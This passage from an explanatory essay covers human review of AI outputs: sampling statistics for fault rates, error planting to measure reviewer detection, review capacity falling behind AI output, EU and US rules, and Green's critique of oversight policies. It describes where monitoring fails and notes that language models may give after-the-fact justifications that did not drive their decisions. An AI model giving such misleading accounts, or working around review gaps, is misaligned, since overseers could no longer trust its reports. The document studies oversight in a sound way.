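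Changing an input that should make no difference, such as an applicant's postcode, can reveal an influence that the model's explanation leaves out. Researchers have used this method successfully many times, but nobody has measured whether organisations that routinely use it accept fewer badly grounded answers.

The strongest evidence supports testing a system on cases where a suspected shortcut fails. DeGrave and colleagues exposed the COVID-19 networks' shortcuts by testing them on images from other hospitals. The invented yes-or-no system shows why the tester should choose the cases. It guessed in the 6% of test cases where its cue failed, so a random sample of 300 would include about 18 such cases, with nine errors among them. There would be about six more errors elsewhere in the sample, and a tester could easily overlook the pattern. If she chose 100 cases in which the cue fails, she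 would find about 50 errors.

It is hard to know which shortcut to suspect. Researchers on the pneumonia project found the asthma rule because they had trained a readable model on the same data as the neural networks. Organisations that score people or products from tables of named factors can train a readable model too, even if they keep using a less readable one for decisions. With language models, it is probably best to start with changes in the documents or customers the system handles, since a cue that worked on the old ones may not work on the new ones.

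### How many outputs to sample

An organisation that can't check every output can check a random sample. If 1% of outputs have a fault, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. So a reviewer who finds no faults in 300 can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, if a random sample of n outputs has no faults, the reviewer can say with the same confidence that the fault rate is below about 3/n.

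| Fault rate to rule out | Clean outputs needed | Hours, at 20 minutes per check |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 20 |
| 2% | 149 | 50 |
| 1% | 299 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 998 |

Sampling can't protect against rare but disastrous faults, as the last row shows. A system that produces 100,000 outputs a year could have a fault in almost 1,000 of them and still have about an even chance of showing none in a sample of 70. If reviewers do find faults, the upper limit on the fault rate rises. One fault in a sample of 300 is compatible with a rate of up to about 1.6%, and three faults with a rate of up to about 2.6%.

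The sample has to be random. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, checking only those with low stated confidence made a true error rate of 8% look like 2%. A random 100 would have contained eight errors on average, which should have raised suspicion. An organisation can use warning signals to choose most of the outputs it checks and choose the rest at random.

The outputs should also be independent, and the system should stay unchanged. Three hundred letters based on one template are closer to one test than to 300. The count starts again if the supplier updates the model, or if the organisation changes its instructions or starts using the system for other work.

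Even a proper sample can limit the estimated rate only of faults that the reviewer can see. If she notices a share s of faults, 300 outputs in which she finds none put the true rate below about 1%/s. The online workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught about 77% of figures from the wrong year or scope but only 31% of those that broke a rule. For a reviewer who did as well, the limit would be about 1.3% for the first kind of error and 3.2% for the second. If she never notices when an answer rests on unsound grounds, s is zero and the sample sets no limit on how often that happens.

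An organisation can estimate s by planting errors in outputs before review and removing any that remain afterwards. Suppose it plants 40 errors and a reviewer catches 28 (70%). If she also finds 14 genuine errors in the same batch, the best estimate is that the batch contained 14/0.7 = 20 genuine errors and that she missed six. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the genuine ones. Litvak had to replace his first set of planted errors because the AI systems found nearly all of them.

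Sampling can also justify dropping a review. The model that drafted Lijo's briefs made no errors of its own in 140 of them. If those briefs are treated as independent, its error rate was below about 2.1%, well under the 4.5% at which a full check became worthwhile. Lijo admits that this assumption is generous, because the briefs drew on only 20 sets of accounts.

### Review capacity

All these measures take time, and AI tends to produce work faster than an organisation adds reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double completed code changes per engineer within a year. The company nearly reached the goal after ten months.

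| | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Code changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Code changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The volume of code changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. The share of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. If those percentages start from the same period as the volume figures, the number of such changes rose about ninefold, because the total volume also tripled.

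The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written changes weren't followed by more bug fixes, which is some evidence that the thinner review did little immediate harm. But developers reverse only the faults they notice, and a fault missed in a hurried approval may go unnoticed for months. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop. The study did not randomly assign the tools, and it covers one company, which had many new code repositories and unlimited AI budgets.

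Patent offices provide better evidence that time per item matters. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites a study of patent examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they could spend on each application. After being promoted, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were on average less likely to be valid.

According to Naito, review works only if the number of outputs multiplied by the review time each one needs is no more than the reviewers' available time. Suppose a team receives 60 drafts a day and each needs 20 minutes of review, for a total of 20 hours. If its three reviewers have five hours each, either 15 drafts get no review or each draft gets only 15 minutes. The team can solve this by reducing the number of drafts to 45 a day, or by supplying evidence that lets reviewers check each draft properly in 15 minutes.

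Hiring more reviewers solves the shortage only for a while if the load keeps growing. At 30% growth a year, doubling a fixed number of reviewers postpones the shortage by 2.6 years. The model's numbers are assumptions, and no load grows by 30% a year forever. Naito proposes limiting how much material enters review, but the proposal is meant for courts, patent offices and journals, which can't control how much people submit. A company that generates its own drafts is in an easier position, because it can generate fewer.

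Review also limits how much time AI can save. Lijo uses figures from GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional tasks. An expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft, which GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to write. Even if every draft were good enough to accept, the expert would finish only about 3.6 times as fast (404/(4.5 + 109)). OpenAI's announcement gave a figure of roughly 100 times, but that counts only the model's time, so a plan based on it leaves no time for review.

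### What the rules demand

Two articles of the EU's AI Act directly concern review. Article 14 covers the design of high-risk systems, such as those that help select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced guidance from 2011. COSO, a private body sponsored by five accounting and auditing associations, published *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026). Many companies use COSO's framework for internal controls.

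| Rule | Whom it addresses | Main demands | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Companies that supply high-risk systems | A design that lets people understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it | Binding from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployers of most stand-alone high-risk systems | On request, a clear account of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements | Binding, but the start date is open to argument |
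| Federal Reserve | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets | Checks of a model's design and results, continued monitoring, and challenge by independent experts | In effect since 17 April 2026, but not enforceable; excludes generative AI |
| COSO | Any organisation | Validation of AI outputs, with more human review where the risk is higher | Voluntary |

The AI Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that it postponed most of the duties in the Act's Chapter III, which includes Article 14, from 2 August 2026. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the postponement doesn't obviously apply to it. But the right it gives covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those are in Chapter III, so a deployer might argue that nobody can use the right before December 2027.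 Relying on that argument without legal advice would be unwise.

Article 14 is unusual among laws in naming automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It requires suppliers to enable overseers to stay aware of this tendency. The evidence that awareness helps is weak, since even the trained physicians in the first trial did worse with flawed advice. The article also requires oversight to be effective, but it doesn't specify what share of errors reviewers must catch or require anyone to measure it.

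An explanation under Article 86 can be clear but wrong about how the system reached its output. A deployer that asks a language model to justify a decision afterwards may pass on reasons that did not influence the decision. The deployer would do better to record, when the decision is made, which facts the reviewer relied on, and to base the explanation on that record.

The bank guidance comes closest to addressing right answers reached for wrong reasons. It separates "outcomes analysis", which compares a model's outputs with what happened, from "conceptual soundness", which concerns the model's assumptions, data and design. The pneumonia networks would have passed an outcomes analysis on their own hospitals' data, but a review of their conceptual soundness might have led someone to ask why asthma patients survived so often. The guidance also recommends "effective challenge" by people who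 have the expertise, the independence and the standing to get a model changed, a power that Ofqual's advisers lacked.

However, the guidance lets banks assess a model's soundness by comparing it with other models if its theory is hard to examine. Two models that learned from the same data may share a shortcut, which the comparison might not reveal. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the Federal Reserve calls novel and rapidly evolving, so banks have to set their own controls for the systems that produce most of the confident errors in this field.

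COSO advises organisations to treat generative AI outputs "as claims requiring validation" and to require citations for important ones, and it suggests comparing several models' outputs. It also distinguishes two arrangements that can look alike from outside. A company is relying on the AI if the system matches accounting entries to documents and a manager approves them from its output alone, but not if an employee repeats the matching on a sample and records the result. A company that wants to rely on the AI for its financial reporting controls needs stronger evidence that the system works, including a record of the model's version and a reason for the size of any sample.

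COSO advises companies to send an output to a person when the system's confidence falls below a set level, but this lets confident errors through. COSO's example of automatic accounting entries is safer because the company first validates the threshold, then samples the entries whenever the threshold changes. A company that adopts the threshold should also adopt the sampling, and continue it even when nothing has changed.

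### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that call for human oversight and argues that such rules can make matters worse. He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, because they defer to bad advice and override good advice, and that the policies nevertheless make faulty systems seem acceptable. An agency can answer complaints about an algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and it can blame that person when something goes wrong. Naito cites the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for someone who takes the blame without having had real control, a "moral crumple zone".

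Much of the experimental evidence supports the first criticism, but it also suggests a reply, that reviewers catch many errors. Beck and colleagues' participants found most of the misspelt and misplaced figures, all of which would have gone through if nobody had looked. An agency that abolished review because it is imperfect would lose these corrections. Green can accept this, since he objects to treating review as sufficient, but it means his evidence is a reason not to rely on review alone rather than a reason to abolish it.

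Defenders of the laws can add that a duty gives people something to enforce. If a job applicant can show that the reviewer had ten seconds per file and no power to change the result, the employer has a legal problem that it wouldn't have without the AI Act. This reply depends on regulators and courts examining how review works in practice. If they accept a written policy and a signature, Green's second criticism still applies.

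Another reply is that an AI system with poor oversight may still make fewer mistakes than the people it replaces. That can be a good reason to use the system, but then the agency should defend it on its error rate, not on the presence of a reviewer. But Naito points out that if the number of decisions grows faster than the error rate falls, more people are harmed even though each decision is safer.

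Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and produce evidence that its form of oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the system. The agency could still keep its reviewers. It could supply part of the evidence by planting errors among their cases and publishing how many they caught and how long they had for each case. The test cases should include some right answers with unsound grounds, and some sound outputs so that a reviewer can't do well by rejecting everything. If reviewers catch only a third of the serious errors under normal working conditions, the agency can't use their approval as its reason for trusting the system.
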